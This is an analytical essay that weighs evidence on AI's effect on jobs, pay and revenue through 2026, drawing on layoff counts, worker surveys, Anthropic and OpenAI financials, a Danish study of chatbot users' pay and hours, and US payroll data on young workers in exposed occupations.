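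The monthly figures are also too erratic to track AI's ability to replace workers, which didn't drop sharply between May and October and then recover in November. A few large announcements can dominate a month. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) reported that in November Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, and that the insurer Allstate was planning to reduce its staff through AI. Challenger recorded 16,807 cuts that month at makers of consumer products and 5,711 at insurers. It also recorded 15,790 cuts in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble is based, and 7,160 in Illinois, where Allstate is based. These two companies may well account for nearly all of the 20,992 cuts attributed to AI that month.

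If so, many of November's cuts are plans for the next four years. Challenger counts announcements, and a company can change its mind or wait for people to retire. But the count misses employers who stop hiring, which is an easier way to shrink a workforce than dismissing people.

Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) that consumer products makers and insurers were now citing AI, "not just technology companies". This is one sign that the effect is spreading, but only a few companies are behind the figure, so one month is not enough to establish a trend.

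### Did AI cause the layoffs?

Challenger's count records the reasons employers give for layoffs, and "we are using AI" sounds better to shareholders than "we hired too many people" or "sales are weak". Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, has criticised executives who blame AI for layoffs. He too has an interest in how layoffs are explained, since a public that associates AI with dismissals may turn against the companies that buy Nvidia's chips.

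Amazon's layoffs in October 2025 show how unclear AI's role in job cuts can be. The company told staff that it would cut about 14,000 office jobs and described AI as the most transformative technology since the internet. Many people concluded that AI was replacing the workers. Two days later the chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that AI was not really the reason, at least not yet, and that Amazon had built up too many layers of management.

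Some companies cut staff to concentrate on AI. NDTV Profit's *Over 50% Americans Believe AI Will Snatch Job Of Someone* reports that the software company Intuit announced it would lay off 17 percent of its workforce to simplify its operations and focus on its main bets, including AI. Those employees may have lost their jobs because of AI even if no model could do their work.

Technology companies, which account for 26 percent of all the cuts announced in 2026, also hired heavily during the pandemic. Andy Challenger said in Bloomberg's *US Companies Announce Most October Job Cuts in Over 20 Years* (2025) that some industries were still correcting for that hiring boom.

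Employers can also sincerely overestimate what AI can do. Wilkins recounts in *Research Finds That AI Has Already Replaced Work* that the payments company Klarna replaced workers with AI and then had to hire people back. The linguist Emily Bender expected the effects of AI to depend on how many managers believed the people selling it. In her view, many people could lose their jobs to AI that can't do those jobs. Such a layoff would still be an actual impact under Newport's rule, though probably a less lasting one.

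These reasons suggest that Challenger's figure is too high, but there are also reasons to think it is too low. A company that fears bad publicity can call its layoffs a "restructuring" and never mention AI. Gallup found that only 1 percent of laid-off workers named AI or automation as the main reason, while many named restructuring or the elimination of their role (Revell, 2026, *Workers who don't use AI more likely to be laid off*). AI could have led to some of those layoffs without the workers knowing.

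Finding the cause requires comparing employers or workers affected by AI with similar ones who aren't, as economists do with payroll records and government registers. A survey by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reported in People Matters' *Goldman Sachs links 208,000 job cuts to AI since 2023* (2026), is a rough first step. Among employers using AI, 11 percent had reduced their workforce over the previous year, and few of those considered AI a major reason. The share that had added staff was more than three times as large. This doesn't prove that AI creates jobs, because growing companies may be more likely to buy new technology.

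The size of the count matters more for the null hypothesis than its accuracy. Employers have attributed 214,218 job cuts to AI since Challenger began tracking it as a reason in 2023, equal to 0.13 percent of the roughly 160 million people who work in the United States. Even if AI had caused ten times as many, the share would be about 1.3 percent. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market data firm Lightcast, says in Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) that the data show no mass replacement of workers.

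### Asking workers themselves

The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon asked workers directly. He commissioned the polling company YouGov to survey 1,250 employed American adults about AI between 30 July and 4 August 2026, and described the results in Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026). About 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. About 6 percent said they had found a job that didn't exist before AI, and about 9 percent said they had received a promotion or other advancement they believed was related to it. Dixon, who calls himself an AI pessimist, was surprised that so few had lost a job.

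If we treat the sample as random, the 95 percent confidence interval around the 3 percent is about 2 to 4 percent. That rules out as many as 10 percent of employed people having had this experience, if the respondents answered correctly and the sample is representative.

The main problem is that YouGov interviewed only people with jobs. Anyone who lost a job to AI and hadn't found another was missing. But adding the unemployed would change the result less than one might expect. The unemployment rate was 4.1 percent, so if 10 percent of the unemployed had lost a job to AI, the figure for everyone working or looking for work would be

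0.959 × 3 + 0.041 × 10 ≈ 3.3 percent

Even if it were 30 percent of the unemployed, the total would be only about 4.1 percent. That total would still leave out people who have stopped looking for work, and Dixon notes that the workforce was shrinking at the time.

Three percent of a workforce of 160 million is 4.8 million people, about 22 times the cuts in Challenger's entire count. Challenger mostly counts announcements from large companies, which could explain some of the difference. Survey error may explain another part, because a few careless answers can badly distort an estimate of something rare. If 2 percent of the people who had *not* lost a job to AI said that they had, the true figure would be about 1 percent. Even honest workers often don't know why they lost a job. Between 3 and 4 percent of respondents weren't sure about each of Dixon's questions, about as many as said they had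 lost a job.

The answers about promotions are probably even less reliable, since people like to think their skills earned them the promotion. Even if we accept every answer and assume nobody said yes twice, the three groups add up to 18 percent of workers, far from a majority.

Changes within jobs are more common. Wilkins reports that in a survey of 2,000 adults by Epoch AI and Ipsos, 20 percent of full-time workers said AI had taken over tasks they used to do, and 15 percent said it had given them new ones. Most people who have lost tasks to AI have evidently kept their jobs so far.

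### A hundred million users

In 2023 Newport thought ChatGPT might never have more users than the 100 million people then trying it. Sostav's *Число пользователей с платной подпиской на ChatGPT превысило 100 млн* (2026) reports that it had more than 1.2 billion weekly users by December 2026. More than 100 million of them paid, up from 50 million in February.

If anything, the comparison understates his error, because the 100 million figure from early 2023 was an estimate of how many people used ChatGPT at least once a *month*. He never said this peak was likely, only that it wasn't "a weird thesis", but it was wrong by a factor of twelve.

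OpenAI compiles these figures, and a weekly user may have asked only one question. ChatGPT's users make up about 15 percent of the world's population. AI use is much more common in the United States, where about half the adults in the Epoch and Ipsos survey had used an AI tool in the past week. Newport left open whether using AI once a week counts as a notable impact. If it does, the null hypothesis is already close to false for Americans.

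### How large is the market?

Newport's other scenario was that OpenAI's revenue would climb and then dwindle. *What if A.I. Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* (August 2025) reports two sceptics' estimates of the size of the generative AI market. The technology analyst Ed Zitron told Newport that it was "a fifty-billion-dollar market, not a trillion-dollar market". Gary Marcus agreed, but added that it might be a hundred billion.

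Neither defined the market or gave a date, though Newport asked about "the coming years". The fairest definition is probably what customers pay in a year for language models and for products that consist mainly of one. It excludes chips and data centres, which AI companies buy to serve those customers. Zitron seems to have meant something similar, since he compared the $560 billion that large technology companies had invested over eighteen months with about $35 billion in revenue from AI.

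OpenAI and Anthropic are the most useful companies to look at, because nearly all of their revenue comes from language models. OpenAI's figures come from an investor presentation described in *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (PYMNTS, 2026). Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026 and added its third-quarter results in November. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) summarises those results.

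| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth over the previous quarter | about 50 percent | 47 percent |
| Operating loss | $10.9 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | −109 percent | 15 percent |

At this rate the two companies would take in about $108 billion a year, $68 billion of it going to Anthropic. Zitron's forecast has therefore failed, unless the market soon shrinks sharply. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, so it will pass $50 billion for the calendar year if its fourth-quarter revenue matches its third.

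Marcus's upper figure is wrong by a smaller margin. The two companies may still finish 2026 with combined revenue under $100 billion, because their revenue was much lower in the spring. Sales by Google, Microsoft and the Chinese developers would very likely put the market above that, but those companies sell language models together with other products, so outsiders can't easily separate out the language model revenue.

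Adding companies' revenues can also count the same money twice. A start-up may sell a coding tool for $20 and pay Anthropic $15 for the model it uses. The two companies then report $35 of revenue, but the customer has paid only $20. OpenAI and Anthropic also count revenue differently. According to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), Anthropic includes the full value of sales through its cloud partners, while OpenAI includes only its own share of some such sales. This makes Anthropic look somewhat larger by comparison, but it can hardly make a forecast of $50 billion correct.

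Zitron was nevertheless right that AI wasn't a trillion-dollar market in 2025, and it still isn't one. Revenue would have to grow about ninefold from its present rate of $108 billion to reach a trillion. The present rate is still proportionally closer to his figure than to the one he was mocking.

Revenue has not dwindled either. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third, but four quarters at 47 percent would multiply its revenue by almost five. Newport's scenario could still come true before the window ends, but there is no sign of it so far.

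### What customers pay and what they gain

Revenue measures how much people are willing to pay. What they gain is the difference between what a product is worth to them and its price, and that difference can rise while revenue falls. Suppose that homework help is worth $30 a month to a student who buys it for $20. The seller has $20 of revenue and the student is $10 better off. If the student switches to a free chatbot that works equally well, revenue from that student falls to zero and the student is $30 better off. (This leaves aside whether getting the answers is good for the student's education.)

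More than 90 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users pay nothing, so apart from some advertising income, OpenAI's revenue doesn't include whatever they gain. Price cuts also keep some of customers' gains out of revenue. Nolan reports that lower prices and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million, money its customers kept.

Revenue can overstate the gains too. Companies may buy AI because their competitors have it or because their managers overestimate it. The programmers in METR's first trial believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down, so presumably they would have paid for it.

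Repeat purchases are better evidence of a product's value than first purchases, because the customer has already used it. Anthropic reported "net revenue retention" of about 900 percent in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), meaning its existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year before. Curiosity can't plausibly explain that increase, though customers overestimating how much the tools help might explain some of it.

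Much of this money comes from a small number of businesses. About 250 of Anthropic's customers each brought in at least $10 million over twelve months, and its coding tool is one of the main reasons its sales have overtaken OpenAI's. Anthropic's high revenue therefore partly reflects the change in programming, so someone who has already counted that change as evidence that language models matter shouldn't also count the revenue in full.

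### Losses and circular deals

A company that sells below cost will attract more customers than one that has to cover its expenses. OpenAI's adjusted margin of −109 percent means that it spends about $2.09 for every dollar it takes in, and some of its users would leave if they had to pay the full cost. It is hard to estimate how many, because the expenses include developing future models as well as running the current ones, so OpenAI could lose billions overall and still make money on each answer.

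Anthropic's customers come much closer to covering its costs. It had operating expenses of $17.5 billion against revenue of $17 billion, a loss of about 3 percent of revenue, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing power. Its adjusted margin was 15 percent, but that figure leaves out employees' stock-based pay and $2 billion in charges for matching their donations to charity.

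The much larger losses in the headlines have little to do with demand. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year. According to an article that Tsai (2026) quotes in *Anthropic S-1*, $72.4 billion of this was an accounting adjustment. Investors held notes that they could convert into Anthropic shares. As investors became more optimistic about the company and its value rose, the notes rose in value too, and accounting rules treat that increase as a cost to the company.

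Circular deals are a better reason for suspicion. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends the money renting the cloud company's computers. The cloud company reports $10 billion in sales, but no outside customer has bought anything.

Anthropic has arrangements of this kind. When it went public in November, companies including Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet bought $26 billion of its shares in a private sale, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). These companies make or rent out the hardware AI developers need. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing, with partners including Amazon and Google, which each own more than $100 billion of its shares.

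Such deals mostly inflate the suppliers' sales. Investment in Anthropic doesn't count as revenue, so the $17 billion is what customers paid for its models. The deals would distort that figure only where an investor is also a customer, or where a start-up with few paying customers of its own buys Claude with investors' money. Some of Anthropic's suppliers are also customers, and the revenue total doesn't separate their purchases from everyone else's.

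The deals affect how long Anthropic can keep its current prices. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that $69.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments are due within twelve months, slightly more than its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. It can pay, because it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before selling shares to the public. But if revenue stops growing, Anthropic will eventually have to charge more or buy less computing power, and investors will learn how many of its customers were buying because of the price.

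## The Danish study that found no effect on pay or hours

Neither layoff announcements nor revenue figures show how the same workers would have fared without AI. To try to find out, Anders Humlum of the University of Chicago and Emilie Vestergaard of the University of Copenhagen asked Danish workers whether they used chatbots, then checked their pay and hours in government records. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) reported no effect on either. Ten months later, they revised the study and renamed it *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026). The new version again found no effect on pay or hours, but described workplaces as changing quickly nonetheless.

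The Danish study is the strongest evidence so far for the AI null hypothesis because it found no effect on pay, and its estimates are precise enough to rule out a sizeable one.

### The survey and the records

Statistics Denmark can reach every Dane through a digital mailbox. In late 2024 the researchers used it to invite 115,000 people in 11 occupations: teachers, journalists, software developers, accountants, office clerks, financial advisers, legal staff, and workers in marketing, human resources, customer service and IT support. Economists call these occupations AI-exposed because a language model could do or speed up some of their tasks, whether or not anyone in them uses one.

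The 2025 version describes about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. The current version reports 24,796 complete responses that the researchers could link to the records, or 21.6 percent of the people invited. People who answer a survey about chatbots may be unusually keen on them. To check this, Humlum and Vestergaard randomly varied the prize for taking part between 1,000 and 10,000 kroner. Larger prizes attracted slightly more people, but the answers were much the same whatever the prize.

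About 60 percent of the respondents had used a chatbot for work, and the main analysis counts all of them as users, including people who had tried one only a few times. About 43 percent of workers said their employer encouraged chatbot use, and only 6 percent said their employer prohibited it.

### Difference-in-differences

Chatbot users in the study earn more than non-users of the same age, sex, experience and occupation. The gap is about 9 percent for users whose employers encourage chatbots and about 4 percent for other users. This doesn't mean chatbots raised their pay, because better-paid people tend to have jobs that involve such tools. In 1993 the economist Alan Krueger found that people who used computers at work earned more than those who didn't, and four years later John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke found much the same for people who used pencils.

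Humlum and Vestergaard therefore used difference-in-differences, a method that compares how much each group's pay changed:

effect = change for users − change for non-users

Here is an invented example, in kroner a month.

| | November 2022 | December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 42,000 | 44,100 | +5 percent |
| Non-users | 40,000 | 42,000 | +5 percent |

In December 2024 the users earn 5 percent more than the non-users, the same gap as before ChatGPT came out. Both groups' pay has risen 5 percent in two years, so the estimated effect of chatbots is zero. If the users' pay had instead risen 8 percent, to 45,360 kroner, the estimate would be 3 percentage points.

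The method assumes that without chatbots, the pay of both groups would have grown at the same rate. Humlum and Vestergaard could partly check this because the records go back to before ChatGPT. Users' pay was already growing slightly faster then, so the main estimates subtract that earlier trend. If users had been gaining half a percentage point a year on non-users, for example, they would be a point further ahead after two years even without chatbots.

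Ambitious people may be more likely both to try chatbots and to get raises. An employer's policy depends less on any one employee's ambition, so the researchers also compared workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use with workers whose employers did not. Encouraged workers were 36 percentage points more likely to use chatbots, but their pay grew no differently.

### Pay and hours

| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
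|---|---|---|
| Pay records end | June 2024 | December 2024 |
| Time since ChatGPT's launch | about a year and a half | about two years |
| Average time users said they saved | 2.8 percent of working hours | 3.0 percent |
| Average effects on pay ruled out | above 1 percent | above 2 percent |

Recorded hours didn't change either. The limit of 2 percent is looser than the earlier one even though the records cover six more months, probably because the method changed. The later version estimates the effect separately for each year and compares users only with non-users whose employers don't encourage chatbots.

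An average of zero could hide large gains for the few people who use chatbots heavily. But Humlum and Vestergaard found no gain in pay among daily users, people who had started within a year of ChatGPT's launch, people who said they saved more than an hour on each day of use, or users whose employers offered encouragement, training and a company chatbot together. The estimates for these groups are less precise than those for the full sample because the groups are smaller. Estimates for single occupations are even less precise, and the 2025 version of the paper could generally rule out only effects above 6 percent for them. Judged against a 2 percent margin, the result for software developers alone is inconclusive.

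Workplaces that encouraged chatbots employed as many people as one would have expected without them, and the researchers could rule out differences above 2 percent. They also looked at workers aged 22 to 25, whose jobs have declined in several of these occupations in Denmark, as in the United States. Their share of employment at encouraging workplaces had changed by no more than a third of a percentage point relative to other workplaces. If every encouraging workplace had seen the largest fall the data allow, chatbots would explain

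0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.14 percentage points

of a total decline of about 0.6. Humlum and Vestergaard call this a small fraction. It is nearly a quarter, which is not negligible, although it is the most extreme value the data allow and the best estimate is close to zero.

### New tasks and new occupations

The time savings are the users' own estimates. The study counts a person who used a chatbot once a week and saved between 15 minutes and an hour each time as saving 37.5 minutes in a 40-hour week, or 1.6 percent. Average savings ranged from 0.7 percent for teachers to 6.1 percent for marketing professionals. Controlled experiments had found gains of more than 15 percent, but they tested tasks that suited the tool. The typical Danish user opened a chatbot every third or fourth day and saved 6 to 7 percent of the working time on those days. Users may have overestimated even these savings, as the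 programmers in METR's first trial did.

Of the users who saved time, 85 percent spent at least some of that time on other tasks at work, and fewer than 10 percent took more breaks or leisure. This helps explain why recorded hours stayed the same.

Among users whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots, about 8 percent had taken on new tasks that the tools had created, and the share was roughly twice as high where employers encouraged their use. About 42 percent of the new tasks involved producing something, such as a first draft or an analysis. Around 35 percent involved checking the chatbot's work or making sure that people used it properly, and about a quarter involved fitting chatbots into existing routines. Not all of this new work was progress, since many teachers reported that they now had to detect homework written by AI. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot had new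 work because of them.

The records do show that between November 2022 and December 2024, users became more likely than non-users to move into a new occupation, especially IT support or office work. The difference was equivalent to about 4 percent of a full-time job, roughly as if four more users in every hundred had moved. A calculation that allows for earlier trends gives 1.3 percent for all users and 4.1 percent for daily users. Those who moved tended to enter better-paid occupations, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of Danish workers in general.

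Chatbots may help people into better jobs by giving them expertise they would otherwise lack, but the new job may also have led to the chatbot use, because people who have just started an unfamiliar job have more reason to ask for help. The 12-point figure is even weaker evidence, because it compares people who changed occupation with everyone else, and people often change occupation to earn more. A comparison with non-users who also changed occupation would be more informative. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that the cause could run either way, and that too few people changed occupation to affect average pay.

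### How much of a gain reaches pay

Pass-through is the share of a productivity gain that reaches workers' pay. In the 2025 version, Humlum and Vestergaard estimated it by asking users how much time chatbots saved them and how much chatbots had changed their earnings. Reported earnings gains were only 3 to 7 percent as large as the reported time savings, with the higher figure at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. The estimate relies on workers' own answers, and the pay records are not precise enough to confirm it.

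These percentages are easy to misread. Rowe (2025), in *Study*, told readers of the technology site Tech.co that AI had "boosted pay by 3%-7%". The actual calculation is

change in pay = time saved × pass-through

If workers save 3 percent of their time and 3 to 7 percent of that gain reaches their pay, their earnings rise by 0.09 to 0.21 percent. Someone earning 40,000 kroner a month would get 36 to 84 kroner more. This is consistent with users' own answers, since about 98 percent reported no effect on their earnings.

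This is low compared with an earlier Swedish study, which estimated that 26 percent of a change in a worker's own productivity reached their pay, as did 10 percent of a change in the whole firm's productivity. Chatbot users may get less because their managers don't know how much time they save, or because they spend the extra time on less valuable tasks. Some may also be content with an easier day for the same pay.

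The next table shows which combinations the 2 percent limit excludes.

| Time saved | Pass-through | Change in pay | Ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | any | 0 | no |
| 3 percent | 3 percent | 0.09 percent | no |
| 3 percent | 7 percent | 0.21 percent | no |
| 20 percent | 7 percent | 1.4 percent | no |
| 3 percent | 100 percent | 3 percent | yes |
| 20 percent | 26 percent | 5.2 percent | yes |

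Humlum and Vestergaard therefore can't tell from the pay records whether a chatbot is useless or saves people 3 percent of their time. To detect a change of 0.2 percent, they would need a confidence interval about ten times narrower. Because precision grows with the square root of the sample, that would take about a hundred times as many respondents, or 2.5 million, but the 11 occupations employ fewer than half a million Danes.

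If only 7 percent of the gain reaches pay, as in the fourth row, a chatbot could save its users a whole day each week without breaking the 2 percent limit. Time savings would have to exceed 2 ÷ 0.07, or about 29 percent, to break it. The evidence that chatbots saved little time in 2024 therefore comes from the survey, not the records. The records do show that by the end of that year chatbots had not caused the upheaval in users' average pay or hours that many people had expected, because a change of 5 or 10 percent would have been obvious.

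A tool can also benefit firms without changing how many people they employ. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues studied more than 12,000 firms in Europe and the United States and estimated that adopting AI of any kind raised labour productivity at the European firms by 4 percent, with no loss of jobs.

### What the study could miss

The pay records stop in December 2024, only 19 months into Newport's window and well before coding agents worked reliably. Humlum and Vestergaard reply that pay showed no sign of starting to rise and that even the earliest users had gained nothing. Their reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks the chatbots of 2023 needed a little more time, but it doesn't apply to agents, which can do work those chatbots couldn't.

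By 2026 some people were saving far more time. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 38,375 American adults from that summer. Most workers (55 percent) still didn't use AI regularly, but 9 percent said it saved them at least eight hours a week, and this group accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. Eight hours is a fifth of a 40-hour week. At the Danish rates of pass-through, saving that much time would raise pay by 0.6 to 1.4 percent, an effect that a study as precise as the Danish one could still miss.

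Newer Danish data raise more doubt about the result for jobs. In *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (2026), Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler of Denmark's central bank followed firms that first used AI in 2023. They estimated each firm's employment trend from 2021 and 2022, then measured how far the firm later departed from it. Compared with firms that reported no AI use, the adopters were about 6 percent below their trend after two years and 11 percent below it by late 2025. They had hired fewer people rather than dismissing more, especially in AI-exposed occupations. Wages hadn't changed, and the whole employment gap came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff.

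The later end date can't fully explain why Humlum and Vestergaard found no such gap, because it was already 6 percent at about the time their records end. Firm size may also matter. Their survey sampled workers, so large workplaces probably count for more in their averages, and large firms in the central bank's data showed no shortfall either. The central bank's method also has a weakness. Firms that grow unusually fast for two years often slow down afterwards, so if adopters had been growing that way, a gap would have opened even if AI did nothing. But that wouldn't easily explain why the shortfall was so much larger in exposed occupations (25 percent) than elsewhere (7 percent). Bonin and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap, and they found the adopters too small to affect employment in the whole economy. Still, the Danish evidence of no effect is now stronger for pay than for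 jobs.

Danish wages might be too rigid for an effect on pay to appear. Collective agreements cover 81 percent of workers, and nearly all teachers under such agreements have centrally negotiated wages. But software developers and most marketing professionals negotiate with their own employers. These two groups reported the largest time savings, yet their pay didn't respond any more than the teachers' did. This comparison is limited evidence against the rigidity explanation, because the estimates for single occupations are too imprecise to show a small difference between developers and teachers.

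Low use of AI can't explain the result either. According to *Prompting Change* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), 41 percent of Danish firms use AI, the highest share in the European Union and twice the average.

The hardest problem is that chatbots may also affect people who don't use them. Suppose chatbots cause pay in an occupation to grow by 3 percent instead of 5, for users and non-users alike. Everyone earns about 2 percent less than they otherwise would, but difference-in-differences gives an effect of zero because pay grew equally in both groups. Economists call this the "missing intercept".

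Humlum and Vestergaard have three replies. The most convincing is that the 11 occupations have kept a steady share of all Danish hours and earnings, about 20 percent, which would be unlikely if chatbots had depressed pay across all of them. The second is that 99.5 percent of non-users said chatbots hadn't affected their earnings, but few people could know whether their last raise would have been larger without chatbots. The third is a mathematical model in which chatbots affect non-users only through changes at the firms and among the workers that adopt them. Those changes were close to zero, so the effect on everyone else should be too. The model leaves out employers who stop hiring because they expect AI to do the work later, a possibility that Humlum and Vestergaard raise themselves.

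Comparing whole occupations partly avoids the problem, because an occupation's average pay includes the pay of non-users. Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for the United States in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*. They found that earnings in highly exposed occupations rose after ChatGPT's launch, while unemployment stayed the same. However, anything else that raised pay in those occupations at the time could look like an effect of AI. Their result differs from the Danish one on pay, but it doesn't support the idea that chatbots were lowering pay for everyone in exposed jobs.

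### From "small effects" to "rapid currents"

Humlum and Vestergaard changed their interpretation between the two versions, although the main result hardly changed. In 2025 they wrote that their findings "challenge narratives of imminent labor market transformation". They subtitled the 2026 version "Early Labor Market Transformation under Generative AI".

The researchers now compare the flat pay figures to the bottom of a "productivity J-curve". When a major technology arrives, firms first spend time and money on training and reorganisation, and the gains appear in the statistics only later. In a summary of *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum says the changes at work "have not yet surfaced in workers' paychecks".

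The word "yet" implies a forecast that pay will rise, which doesn't count under Newport's Impacts rule. The new tasks do count, because they are actual impacts. But firms also reorganise around tools that turn out to disappoint, and average pay would be just as flat in that case. The 2025 title is poor evidence that AI does little, because the researchers no longer describe their result that way. The 2026 title is equally poor evidence of a transformation in living standards, because average pay and hours still haven't changed.

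Statistics Denmark records these workers' pay every month, so Humlum and Vestergaard can check whether the early users' pay has since grown faster than other workers' pay. But if pass-through stays at 7 percent, the time saved would have to grow roughly tenfold before a study of this size could detect a difference in pay.

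## Young workers in AI-exposed occupations

Humlum and Vestergaard could attribute little of the decline in young people's office jobs in Denmark to chatbots. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) documents a similar decline in American payroll records and is the best-known evidence against the AI null hypothesis. The three Stanford economists first published the paper in August 2025 and have revised it since. Its title compares young workers, who may feel the effects of AI before anyone else, to the canaries that miners used to detect gas.

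The records come from ADP, which runs payroll for firms that together employ more than 26 million American workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the firms that appear in the data every month from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms have between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in total.

To rank occupations by exposure, they mainly used a score that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. Eloundou's team had GPT-4 go through a standard list of each occupation's tasks and judge whether a language model could at least halve the time each one takes. The score is

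exposure = (tasks a model could speed up alone + ½ × tasks it could speed up with extra software) ÷ all tasks

Brynjolfsson and colleagues divided the occupations into five groups by this score. Mathematicians, court reporters and proofreaders are among the most exposed, and nursing aides are less exposed, according to slides by one of the three economists (Chandar, 2026, *AI and Labor Market Trends*).

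### A gap of 19 percent

Between November 2022 and June 2026, total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent, and employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4 percent. There is no sign of mass job losses in those figures. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 young workers in the exposed occupations in 2022, there would now be 110 if they had kept pace with the others. There are 89, so the shortfall is

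1 − 89 ÷ 110 ≈ 19 percent

Workers aged 35 to 49 in the same exposed occupations gained about 10 percent, so the trouble does not extend across the occupations as a whole.

The 19 percent is easy to mistake for the share of young people who lost their jobs. The exposed occupations employed about 57 percent of the age group in 2022, so the change for every 100 young workers looks like this:

| Occupations | November 2022 | June 2026 |
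|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed groups | 57 | 51 |
| Three less exposed groups | 43 | 47 |
| Total | 100 | 98 |

Total employment at these ages fell by only about 2 percent. If a graduate becomes a nursing aide instead of a proofreader, the first row falls and the second rises. Both changes widen the gap, even though nobody is out of work. The graduate may still be worse off. Employment at these ages would also probably have grown otherwise, since it grew in every older age group.

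People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so the shortfall equals roughly 1 percent of all the jobs in it. Even if AI caused the entire shortfall, a gap of that size would have little effect on most people's lives, though it would notably affect people trying to start a career.

### Fewer hires

The gap seems to have opened because employers hired fewer young people. The rate at which young workers leave their jobs has fallen since 2022, by at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. An employer can quickly reduce its number of workers in this age group without dismissing anyone, because roughly a quarter of the group turns 26 every year.

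An ordinary hiring slump would also sharply reduce employment among young workers in exposed jobs. Since 2022, American employers have been hiring and dismissing fewer people of all ages. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so more of the people in them start work at 22 or later and depend on employers hiring at that time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21.

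Their most direct evidence that AI is responsible comes from Anthropic's data on how people use Claude, which distinguish between handing a task over to the model and working on it with the model. Young workers' employment has fallen in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over, but not in those with heavy collaborative use. One standard deviation more handing over was associated with employment growth about 10 percentage points lower at ages 22 to 25, about 4 points lower at 26 to 30, and almost no different after 50. It is hard to see why a rise in interest rates, for example, would produce this pattern, though occupations whose tasks are easy to hand over may have other things in common.

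Base salaries have moved similarly in occupations with more and less exposure to AI. The salary data leave out bonuses and company shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

### What changed in the revisions

The headline estimate of the employment gap between more and less exposed young workers has risen from 13 to 16 to 19 percent, but those figures don't all measure the same thing. The 16 percent, from the November version of Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), came from a regression that controlled for shocks to individual firms by comparing more and less exposed young workers at the same firm in the same month. If a bank cut employment equally in all its occupations because business was bad, the cut would not affect the estimate. The 19 percent has no such control. Measured that way, the gap grew from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026, a smaller increase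 than the headline figures suggest.

In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) improved the way they match job titles to occupations. They reported that the estimates with firm controls still point in the same direction but now depend more on the choice of specification. This somewhat weakens the case for the 2025 paper for readers who trusted it mainly because of its firm-level controls.

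ADP's clients are also larger than the average American firm, and more of their employees work in exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked their results against the American Community Survey, a large government survey, for 2022 to 2024. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 13 points behind the least exposed fifth in the payroll data, but only 2 points behind in the survey, with a confidence interval from 5.5 points behind to 1 point ahead.

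The gap in professional, information and financial services is similar in the two sources, at 23 points in the payroll data and 21 in the survey. The sources differ on education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's exposed jobs growing much faster than their other jobs. A change in how the Census Bureau weights the survey's answers may explain part of the difference, but even without the weights the survey's overall gap is only about 5 points. So the decline in office industries looks real, but the 19 percent figure probably overstates the gap in the whole economy. Some young people may have found exposed jobs at hospitals, schools or small firms that aren't in the payroll sample.

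### Five other studies

Several other groups of researchers looked for the same effect in 2026, and they did not all find it.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no spike in unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026. They used the Current Population Survey, the source of the official US unemployment rate, to study people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer enrolled in education. Unemployment in this group is always nearly two percentage points higher in summer, when new graduates arrive, so they compared 2026 with the previous four summers. They also found no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. The official rate leaves out people who want a job but haven't looked for one in the past four weeks. Including them raised the rate by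 nearly two points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

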